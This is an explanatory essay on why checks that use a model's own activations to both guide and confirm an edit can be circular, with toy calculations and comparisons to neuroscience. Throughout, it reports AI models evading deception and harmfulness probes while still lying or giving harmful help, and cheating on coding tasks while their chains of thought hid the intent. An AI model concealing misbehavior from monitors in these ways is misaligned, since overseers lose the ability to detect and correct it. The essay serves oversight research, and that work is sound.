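# Circular verification when a model's own activations both guide an edit and confirm it

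## Probes, edits to activations, and the two jobs they are given

As a large language model produces text, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which developers can record. Activations carry information about what the model is doing, so developers use them both to guide an edit and to confirm afterwards that it worked. For example, a developer who wants a model to stop lying, or to lose its knowledge of nerve agents, can use activations to decide what to change. Verification is circular when the same readings guide the edit and confirm it, or when the edit could have altered the readings that the developer later offers as proof. The model can then pass the check and still behave as it did before, because the edit changed only how the behavior shows up in the activations.

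### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, also called representations or hidden states. Activations change with each input, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers learned during training that determine what each layer computes.

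In a real model each list has thousands of entries. Suppose that in a toy model it has three, and that at some layer, on the last token of an answer, the activation is h = (3, 1, 2). A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each entry by a weight of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

With w = (1, −1, 0) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 1. A standard squashing function turns this into a number between 0 and 1, here about 0.73. If the probe is well calibrated, we can read that number as the probability that the answer is deceptive. To find w and b, a researcher collects answers already labeled "honest" or "deceptive", runs the model on them, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. This process doesn't change the model. The vector w is also a direction in the space of possible activations.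 Moving h along w raises the score, while moving h at right angles to w leaves it unchanged.

Probes differ in how they handle multiple tokens and layers. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used only the final token's activations at the middle layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried on Google's model averages the score over every token in the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic joined the activations of all layers into one list and smoothed the score over neighboring tokens, so that a single odd token could not set off an alarm.

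The probe counts an answer as deceptive if its score is above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that score above the threshold. The false positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of honest answers that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. When Cundy and Gleave raised their lie detector's false positive rate from 0 to 25%, its true positive rate rose from about 35% to 99.8%.

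The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Real attacks are rare, and a 1% false-alarm rate over a million innocent requests means 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack when they set their thresholds. For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues fixed the refusal rate at 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and measured how many attacks got through.

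A probe's error rate is only reliable for the kind of data it was measured on, and can be much higher on other data. The token-averaging probe at Google, trained on short prompts, missed about 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 99% of such requests when they were inside very long prompts full of computer code, because the few harmful tokens had little effect on an average over so many harmless ones. The change in input alone caused this increase, since nobody had edited the model or trained it to evade the probe. A better probe design, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the requests in long prompts.

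### Four practices that use activations

**Monitoring** reads activations while the model handles a request and changes nothing in the model, though the reading may trigger a step outside it, such as a second check, a refusal or a review by a person. Monitoring is attractive because it adds little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues put the extra work for a probe on a mid-sized open model at under 400,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model used as the monitor.

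Developers now run such probes on real traffic. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic tested its system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live system to see how it would perform. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the two together marked 0.05% for refusal. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced activation classifiers for two models, Sol and Terra. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI trains these classifiers anew for each model because activation patterns differ between models. This matters for edits because an edited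 model is, to some degree, a different model.

Most of these systems watch for users who try to misuse a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of new papers, noted in January 2026 that the Google and Anthropic systems both do this, and so leave open whether a model's own training could lead it to evade a probe. Other probes monitor the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that activation probes form the lowest layer of the company's monitoring of its internal traffic. The research group FAR.AI reports in *SynthDeception* (2026) that, in test environments, probes can detect deception and sabotage better than strong monitors that see only a model's actions. Activation readings also inform the decision to release a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni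 and colleagues, describes how they translated activations into plain text during the pre-launch audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases where the model had registered that it was under evaluation without writing so, and supported these findings with independent methods.

A probe's score can also be used to train a model, in which case the probe is no longer only a monitor. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correcting its own factual errors when a probe rated those corrections highly.

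**Steering and projection** change the activations, usually while the model runs and without changing its weights. Both start from a direction. A common way to get one is to average the activations over examples that show a behavior and subtract the average over examples that do not. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used this method on simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking, meaning cheating on a task to collect its reward (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). Steering adds a multiple of the direction to h to strengthen or weaken the behavior. Projection subtracts the part of h that lies along the direction.

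In the toy model, projecting out w turns h = (3, 1, 2) into (2, 2, 2), and the probe's score falls from 1 to −1. Every other input would also score −1 after the projection, because w·h is then always zero and only the constant b remains. The new score therefore follows from arithmetic and doesn't show whether the edit changes the model's answers, which depends on whether the model uses that direction. According to Prasad and colleagues, a probe that predicts a concept well shows that the activations contain information about it, but only an intervention that reliably changes behavior shows that the model relies on that information.

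**Unlearning** aims to remove specific knowledge from a model through further training, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, while keeping related knowledge, such as general biology. The training uses one body of text to forget and another to retain. Some methods use only the model's outputs and train it to predict the first body badly. Others adjust the weights until the text to be forgotten produces uninformative activations at a chosen layer, while a second term in the objective keeps the activations on the retained text close to their old values. Both kinds of method make a lasting change to the weights. With the second kind, checking the same layer for the old activation pattern measures the quantity that the training reduced.

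**Latent adversarial training** borrows from an older practice in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Here the search takes place among activations. At each step an algorithm looks for a small disturbance δ, added to the activations at one or more layers, that brings out the unwanted behavior as strongly as possible. The developer then updates the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it. In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that achieve

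min over θ of the max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, δ)

where L measures how badly the model behaves and ε caps the size of the disturbance. The disturbances vanish after training and the new weights stay. The hope is that a model which withstands many disturbances from the inside will also withstand prompts that nobody thought to try.

### What a silent probe can mean

Suppose a team wants to make an assistant more honest. Its test material resembles DolusChat, Cundy and Gleave's set of about 65,000 examples. In one of these, the assistant works for a smartphone app, and its background information includes a log entry about a fault on September 1 that led the app to recommend unsuitable content to minors. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The honest answer mentions the fault, and the deceptive one denies any incident. The team trains a probe on labeled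 answers like these, and it separates them very well. The team then trains the model, using the probe's output to decide which answers to reward, until the probe stays below its threshold on every test question. The team reports that the model no longer deceives.

The report relies on the probe's excellent record, but the team compiled that record on the model's activations before training. Training changed the weights and therefore the activations. The team stopped training once the probe's score had dropped, so any change that lowered the score would have led them to stop. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, where the detector influenced the training labels, some models became honest, while others evaded the detector and kept deceiving in more than 85% of their answers.

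If the team set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe should still flag about one in a hundred answers from an honest model whose activations resemble the old honest ones. No alarms at all over several thousand answers suggests that the activations have moved. The shift may be harmless, since a model that has become more clearly honest could also score lower, but the old error rates no longer apply to the current model.

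Reports like this one tend to combine three different claims. "The behavior is gone" is a claim about the model's outputs and actions, including in situations that the training never covered. "The information is gone" means that no classifier can still use the activations to tell a lie from a true answer. "The detector no longer flags it" means only that one particular w and b now return low scores, which is all the team has observed.

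In the toy model, the old probe can fail even though the activations still distinguish lies from truths. Suppose training has made the first two entries of h equal on every answer, so that the old probe always returns −1. Suppose also that the third entry is 2 when the model lies and 0 when it tells the truth. The old probe gives that entry a weight of zero, so its output is the same in both cases. A new probe with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = −1 would separate lies from truths without error. The model may be lying as often as it did before training.

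Changing a model's behavior is also different from removing information from it. An honest model may need to represent that a statement is false in order to avoid asserting it, so a probe that can still distinguish true from false after the edit does not show that the model is lying. Finding no trace of deception at one layer does not show that the model is honest either, because another layer may carry the information that lying requires. The honesty team therefore needs to support a claim about behavior, and leftover information does not count against that claim. A developer who says that a model has unlearned how to make a pathogen more dangerous is also claiming that the knowledge is gone. If it is still in the weights, a model that never mentions it today may do so after someone else trains it a little further.

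## Tracing what the check shares with the edit

A reviewer can find the weakness in the honesty team's report without running an experiment. The reviewer writes down everything the edit used, then everything the check uses, and marks whatever appears on both lists. Five items deserve a line each. One of them concerns checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training; developers pick one as the final version. For the honesty team, the lists look like this:

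| Item | In the edit | In the check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and examples | Answers labeled honest or deceptive | The same labels, through the probe that learned from them |
| Detector or direction | The probe's w and b | The same w and b |
| Source of the activations | The assistant during training | The assistant after training |
| Layer and form of readout | One layer, linear score | The same layer, linear score |
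| Score that picked the final checkpoint | The probe's score on the test questions | The probe's score on the test questions |

All five lines overlap. Overlaps are not always this obvious, so the lists must include where each item came from. Two probes with different weights still share their labels if both were trained on the same set of labeled answers. Two sets of prompts share a judge if the same language model graded the answers to both.

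### What each overlap can hide

Anything trained on flawed labels picks up their flaws. Suppose the deceptive answers in the honesty team's material were shorter than the honest ones. The probe would learn to detect length as well as deception, and training could then lower its score partly by making every answer longer. A second probe, trained from scratch on the same labeled answers, would also detect length, so its score would fall too and seem to confirm the improvement.

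Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use an extra feature even when it doesn't need it. In their setting, one group of features identifies the concept perfectly. A probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes will still give some weight to another feature if that feature also predicts the label on the examples closest to the boundary.

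Shared examples can also hide how narrow a result is. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, includes a probe trained on a set of instructed lies. The researchers measured its AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. On the same unedited model, the probe scored 0.99 on further examples from that set but 0.73 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs. The researchers refitted their probes repeatedly during training, always on the labeled pairs from the first fit. Afterwards they tested fresh probes on several other kinds of data, including a set not used in training or evaluation.

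If the edit pushed down a detector's score, a low score from that detector afterwards confirms only that the push worked. How much else changed depends on whether the detector reads what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how strongly they affect the model's answer of True or False. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

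Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, but moved the probe's reading about five times as far. Deleting random features flipped 1%. An edit to the probe-only features would therefore look successful on the probe but leave most answers unchanged. These results come from one model giving one-word answers, and deleting the shared features mostly changed True to False rather than making the model more truthful.

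A detector's accuracy can fall to chance while the model still uses the concept. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from two features, one for profession and one for gender. If developers train the classifier against a gender probe until the probe is right only 50% of the time, the classifier may still rely partly on gender, because mixing in some of the gender feature widens the gap between the professions. Researchers had run into a similar problem in 2018, when they tried to remove demographic attributes from text classifiers.

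Even a check with a new detector and new labels usually reads the edited model's activations, which the edit has changed. That change may have nothing to do with evasion. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after routine updates, covering 2,520 combinations. Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a large drop. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, caused a large drop in about 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, meaning a modest amount of further training, did so in 43 to 54%. The rate also varied with the property being probed. Probes for personal information suffered large drops in 57% of all cases, and probes for refusal in 8%.

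In a smaller set of cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Most of the information had survived, but it was no longer where the frozen probe measured it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 256 refusal examples lowered the scores of standard probes by 8.1 points, while quantization alone had no comparable effect. Drift can be much larger in a model that is still in training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes probes that fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A detector that stops firing after an edit may therefore be out of date, even if the edit neither removed what it detects nor led the model to evade it. Developers can avoid the overlap between edit and check by running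 the edited model's text through a frozen reference model, an unchanged copy of the original.

An edit often acts at one layer, and a check at the same layer can miss what survives in others. The harmfulness training in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used a single layer, so the researchers afterwards fitted fresh probes at every layer. Even a full scan doesn't settle which layers drive the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the objects' activations influenced the model's answer, although a probe could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer.

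A linear probe can also miss information that is present in the activations, since it tests only whether a weighted sum of them recovers the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three questions: whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a probe must be to read it. A more flexible probe isn't necessarily better, because it may learn the task from its training examples and report structure that the activations didn't have. Sometimes a probe fails to train, which is no evidence that the information is absent, according to *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026). An edit passes the check when the probe can't recover the property, so a badly trained probe biases the result in the developer's favor.

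The score used to choose the checkpoint is easy to leave off the list because it may not have been part of the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests the chosen checkpoint differently for harmfulness and honesty. For harmfulness, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the lowest score on 100 prompts from one benchmark, provided it kept at least 95% of the original model's general performance. They then reported results on 40 new prompts from a different benchmark, using the same scoring scheme. For honesty, they chose the checkpoint with the best score on 100 MASK prompts and also reported the gain on MASK, from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 depending on the type of probe.

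We can estimate how much that choice might have added to the score. A score near 0.6 on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05. If 30 checkpoints were equally honest and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 0.10 too high on average. Neighboring checkpoints tend to make the same mistakes on the same prompts, which reduces the bias, and the reported gains of 0.16 to 0.28 are larger than 0.10. The improvement is probably real but somewhat inflated.

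### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this kind of error double dipping, which means using the same data both to choose what to analyze and to analyze it. The standard account is *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) typically measures activity in around 100,000 small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers can't discuss them all, so they select the voxels that respond to whatever they are studying. Some voxels are selected because their random fluctuations happened to match the hypothesis. If researchers then test the hypothesis on the same data, those fluctuations will match it again.

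Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the effect on scans of people who looked at pictures of objects. In one task the volunteers judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels whose activity differed between conditions, using all the scanning runs. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones, which looks like a proper test. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers.

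When the test data were kept out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. So the object finding was real and the task finding was an artifact, although the two had looked equally strong in the circular analysis.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that 57 (42%) of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 made this mistake in at least one analysis. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the distorted result and many distortions may be small. To avoid the mistake, they proposed analyzing the selected voxels in separate data or selecting voxels by a criterion that cannot bias the result, such as anatomy.

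Later guidance kept both remedies. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and three colleagues with a range of views agreed that inference from a circular analysis is never acceptable, but disagreed about whether a paper may print circular estimates even with a warning. Kriegeskorte explains there that "independent" data means data with independent noise, since two data sets with nothing in common would share no true effect either. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) advise researchers to fix their criteria in advance or to set them on different data from those that test the prediction.

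Following that advice takes some discipline. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics until they no longer know which came first. A developer who looks at a probe's score after every training run and then adjusts the settings is in much the same position.

### Where the analogy fails

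The usual remedy in neuroscience, repeating the analysis on a second recording, works because the brain stays the same while researchers analyze it. A spurious effect that came from selecting on noise in the first recording disappears in the second, which has different noise. An edit, however, changes the model being measured. A closer parallel would be a study in which volunteers practiced until certain voxels went quiet, and researchers then took the quiet voxels as proof that a habit had gone. A second scan would find the same voxels quiet even if the habit remained.

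Held-out prompts, which played no part in training or selection, are still necessary. They guard against an edit that works only on its training examples and against a checkpoint picked for a lucky score. They can't correct for shifted activations, because the edit shifts activations on new prompts too. If the honesty team wrote a thousand new test questions, it would address part of the first problem in its table and the checkpoint problem, but it would still be applying the old probe to an altered model.

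Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, offers a broader definition that does fit. An analysis is circular if it tests a hypothesis in a way that almost invariably accepts it, and then accepts it because of that test. Noise can cause this, but Rubinov is mainly concerned with cases where researchers test a new idea against a weak alternative that leaves out what the field already knows. Projecting out a probe's direction and then consulting the same probe, as in the toy model, meets the definition even without noise.

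The second remedy, choosing voxels by anatomy, therefore carries over better to edited models. It works because noise in the recording cannot affect which voxels are chosen. The equivalent for an edited model is a measurement that the edit could shift only by changing the behavior.

### An example with two coordinates

A small calculation shows what probes can and cannot distinguish. Let s be a signal equal to +1 on prompts that elicited the behavior before the edit and −1 on other prompts, with equal numbers of each. At some layer, the unedited model represents s as the activation (2s, 0) plus independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each coordinate. The unedited model misbehaves when s is +1.

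The old probe raises an alarm when the first coordinate is above zero. It goes wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time, so it is right on 97.7% of prompts. A fresh probe, trained from scratch after the edit, finds the signal in whichever coordinate now carries it. Here are four possible states of the model:

| State of the model | Activation, before noise | Old probe | Fresh probe | Behavior |
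|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (2s, 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% | Present |
| Signal moved to the second coordinate and still used | (0, 2s) | 50% | 97.7% | Present |
| Signal deleted | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | Absent |
| Signal kept but disconnected from the output | (2s, 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% | Absent |

The old probe falls to 50% whether the edit deleted the signal or only moved it, and testing it on a million new prompts would only narrow the margin of error. The fresh probe separates those two cases, but it reads 97.7% in three of the four states, including the disconnected model, where the behavior is gone. So neither probe alone identifies removal. Using both doesn't solve the problem, because the unedited and disconnected models give identical readings on each probe. Telling them apart requires checking the models' behavior.

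The disconnected state is plausible because networks do carry information they no longer need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. A developer who requires a fresh probe to score 50% would reject an edit that had stopped the behavior. That requirement is too strict for the honesty team's claim, though not for a claim to have erased dangerous knowledge.

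Two readings of 50% are also inconclusive, at least outside this table. Suppose the edited model stores the signal in the relation between the two coordinates. The activation is at (2, 2) or (−2, −2) when s is +1 and at (2, −2) or (−2, 2) when s is −1, each equally often. The old probe is then right 50% of the time, and no linear probe can do better than about 70%, but a probe that multiplies the two coordinates is right 95.6% of the time.

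The old probe can miss the behavior even when the signal stays in the same coordinate. If the edit subtracts 4 from the first coordinate on every prompt, the old probe flags only 2.3% of the prompts that elicit the behavior, although the two groups are as far apart as before. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a similar result from training models against a fixed harmfulness probe. The scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the probe no longer flagged the harmful ones, which the models kept giving. More generally, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can produce harmful output while activation monitors give normal readings, although performance suffered on a harder task, writing database code.

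Fresh probes in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments could not tell the harmful models from the less harmful ones. The researchers scored Mistral 7B, a small open model, for how much usable help it gave with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version of Mistral 7B | AUROC of a fresh probe | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Trained against a fixed probe | 0.88 | 0.61 |
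| Trained against a probe that the researchers kept updating | 0.87 | 0.06 |

The probe's figure barely changes while the behavior goes from frequent to rare. Even the 0.06 should be read alongside the answers it is based on, because the model almost never refused outright and a large share of its answers to harmful requests were garbled or repetitive.

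## Deciding whether a detector trains the model or only judges it

The honesty team's most important choice, made before any training, was to put its working probe in the training objective, so that answers with low deception scores earned more reward. Most of the overlaps in its table followed from that decision. The team could instead have kept the probe out of training and used it only for validation. It would then have made the model more honest by other means, run the probe once on the finished model, and discarded the model if it failed.

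Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that using a detector to train a model differs in kind from using it only to judge the model. The two uses can look as if they differ only in strength, because both end with a model that passes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on which checks belong in training, summarizes his argument, which rests on a short calculation.

### One test, two uses

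Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend even in situations they never tested. A model trained with a randomly chosen idea from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

If the developer uses the test only for validation, they discard each model that fails and train a new one using another random idea. Out of 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass, so half of the 18 passing models are aligned. In terms of Bayes' rule, aligned models pass nine times as often as misaligned ones, so a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1.

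Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent: for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same weights that is also misaligned but passes. The old probe in the two-coordinate example was this fragile, since subtracting a constant from one coordinate stopped it from firing. Training can then turn a fail into a pass with a small change that doesn't improve alignment. All 100 models pass but only 10 are aligned, so a pass is no evidence that a model is aligned.

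This is a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Passing a test is good evidence if no part of training depended on the test, but may be worthless if the model was trained to pass it.

Real training will usually fall somewhere in between. Let q be the share of would-be failures, aligned and misaligned alike, that training turns into passes without changing what they are. Of the aligned models, 90% pass anyway, and a share q of the remaining 10% now pass as well. Of the misaligned models, 10% pass anyway, and a share q of the remaining 90% join them. The aligned share among passes is therefore

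0.1(0.9 + 0.1q) / [0.1(0.9 + 0.1q) + 0.9(0.1 + 0.9q)]

| q | Models that pass | Aligned share among passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 16% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

The first few evasions cause most of the harm. Of the 82 models that would have failed, 81 are misaligned, so nearly every additional model that passes is misaligned. At q = 0.1, about 8 disguised models pass in addition to the 9 misaligned models that already did. The developer sees the pass rate go up, which looks like progress.

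If training disguises every misaligned model but leaves the aligned ones unchanged, the aligned share of models that pass falls below 10%, to 9%. A test that penalizes a model for admitting mistakes might have this effect, because an honest model with small faults would keep admitting them.

How large q gets depends partly on how the detector is used in training. Nanda's February 2026 post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, distinguishes several methods. One is to add the probe's score to the loss and differentiate through the probe, which gives the training algorithm the exact changes in the activations that would lower the score. Another is to use the score only as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more likely without differentiating through the probe. That pressure is less direct, but it still favors any deceptive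 answer that happens to score well.

The calculation omits a possible benefit of training against a detector, which is that it may make some models better. The variable q counts only disguises. Suppose training gets all 100 models to pass. To match the 50% from validation, it would have to make about 40 of the 81 misaligned models that failed truly aligned. Above that number, training gives a better result than validation and discards no models. Both outcomes occurred in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

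### Limits of rejecting failures

Validation is expensive because, with an 18% pass rate, the developer needs between five and six full training runs on average to get one pass. A company that can afford three runs has a 55% chance that all three fail. It will then be tempted to release a failed model, and only about 1 in 82 of those is aligned. A developer with money for a single run might reasonably care more about raising the odds that the run goes well than about keeping the test independent of training.

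The 50% figure also assumes that the ideas on the list succeed or fail independently, but in practice they tend to come from people who talk to each other and build on the same kind of model. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it is still 50% likely to be aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the second is only 10% likely to be aligned, because the failure was evidence that none of the ideas work. After two failures and a pass, the likelihood is about 1%. A developer who reports only the model that passed therefore leaves out the earlier failures, which the reader needs to know about. Validation helps most when some ideas work and others don't. That seems more likely than all or none of them working, though nobody knows how much the ideas have in common.

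A weak test helps little when few of the candidate models are aligned. If 1% are aligned and aligned models pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. This is a fair objection to relying on validation, but it doesn't justify training on the test instead, because training on such a weak test would mostly teach the model to pass it rather than to be aligned. More tests can improve the odds if they fail for different reasons.

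Repeated selection brings back some of the problems that validation was supposed to avoid. Most developers adjust a failed idea and try again, rather than drawing new ideas at random until one passes. Suppose a developer gives every idea ten slightly different runs and keeps any run that passes, and each misaligned run has an independent 10% chance of passing. Then about 65% of the misaligned ideas and practically all of the aligned ones will produce at least one pass. The aligned share among ideas with a pass drops to 15%, about where it was at q = 0.5, even though the detector was never part of the training objective.

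Selection of this kind still optimizes the model against the detector much more weakly than training does. A developer choosing among ten runs has only ten detector results to use, while an objective that includes the detector can change the weights at every one of thousands of steps. Machine-learning researchers keep using validation sets because overfitting to them, though it happens, is usually far smaller than overfitting to training data. Anyone judging a claim of removal should ask how many attempts there were, including those the developer regarded as debugging.

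A deeper objection is that any test is held back from training only to a degree. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of honest assistants and of the tests people might give them. Developers then reward answers that look honest to a human or to another model. Ordinary training therefore already pushes models toward passing many checks, whether by making them more honest or by teaching them to look honest.

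Work on chains of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, supports this objection. OpenAI had proposed training only against monitors that see the final output, so that the reasoning would stay useful for monitoring. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that the reasoning can become misleading anyway. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize this to its reasoning. Since each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper offers a mitigation for each effect, so these effects are no reason to stop keeping checks out of training. But leaving a check out of the training objective isn't enough to establish that the check is independent.

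### The rule against training on interpretability tools

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues for a firm rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. If a model produces an output X by some method M, and a tool T analyzes M, developers should train only on X, never on M or T, because they rely on T to find out whether the model is misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

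The main example supporting the rule is a set of OpenAI experiments that Zvi discusses. OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalized it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. A little of this training made the model more capable, and it cheated no more than the baseline. After more training, it still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer showed signs of it. In a toy task with one easy cheat, the penalized model cheated less than before but still fairly often, and the monitor no longer caught it. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models.

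OpenAI's setup made evasion easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who pointed out that the monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model only had to hide its intent. A monitor that also saw the edited code might have made honest work the easier option. OpenAI restricted the monitor on purpose to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. The experiments are good evidence about that effect but weaker evidence about detectors in general.

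The best argument for the rule doesn't depend on how often evasion happens. Bronson Schoen points out, in reply to Nanda, that a developer who trains on outputs and worries about the result can still check the model's reasoning and then its activations, but after training on the activations there is nothing further to check. If the bad behavior then seems to have gone, the obvious possibility is that it has become hard to see, and the developer can no longer rely on the activations to find out. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it causes evasion, when the companies should have to prove that it doesn't.

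Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the rule singles out activations without good reason. All training uses some imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and whether activations are a worse stand-in than outputs is an empirical question. Activations may capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched. Training on a detector also doesn't have to break it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find whatever solution is easiest to learn, so fooling the detector only has to be harder than learning the desired behavior.

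Nanda also doubts that there is much to protect yet, having seen no lie detector worth trusting. Nanda points out that interpretability includes many tools, and if linear probes break, more flexible ones may still work. Nanda worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because the model may end up with activations that no probe can read. That didn't happen in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, but those used a small model.

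*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) allows any measure as a training target, provided that measures uncorrelated with the chosen ones remain for validation. It argues that probes suit this arrangement better than chain-of-thought monitors because developers can hold back probes that use different data and layers. If a model stops writing down its bad reasoning and does the same work in its activations, all chain-of-thought monitors lose the ability to detect that reasoning at once.

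The result then depends on the two detectors being "uncorrelated", and they can fail to be in two ways. They may miss the same kinds of misbehavior from the start, or they may start out missing different kinds and get worse together when a developer trains against one of them. The earlier formula covers the second problem. Suppose training has made every model pass the first test, and the developer held back another test that is also right 90% of the time. Let q now be the share of would-be failures on the held-back test that pass because the disguise carries over. If q is zero, half of the models that pass are aligned. If q is 10%, the figure is 35%.

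A developer could estimate that share by training against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the misbehavior that remains. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* concedes that such correlations are hard to measure and recommends caution in the meantime. Without a measurement, the condition is hard to check. Defenders of a flat rule have a point here, because an outsider can at least verify compliance with "never."

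Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* tries to get the benefit of training on a detector without the damage. It accepts the rule against such training for ordinary language models, but describes a system with separate parts for beliefs and desires. The detector reads the beliefs, and its score changes only the desires, so training never directly changes what the detector reads. Byrnes later added that if the system happens on a deceptive plan that escapes the detector, the reward will still make that plan more common. Today's language models don't have separate parts for beliefs and desires, so the honesty team couldn't use this design.

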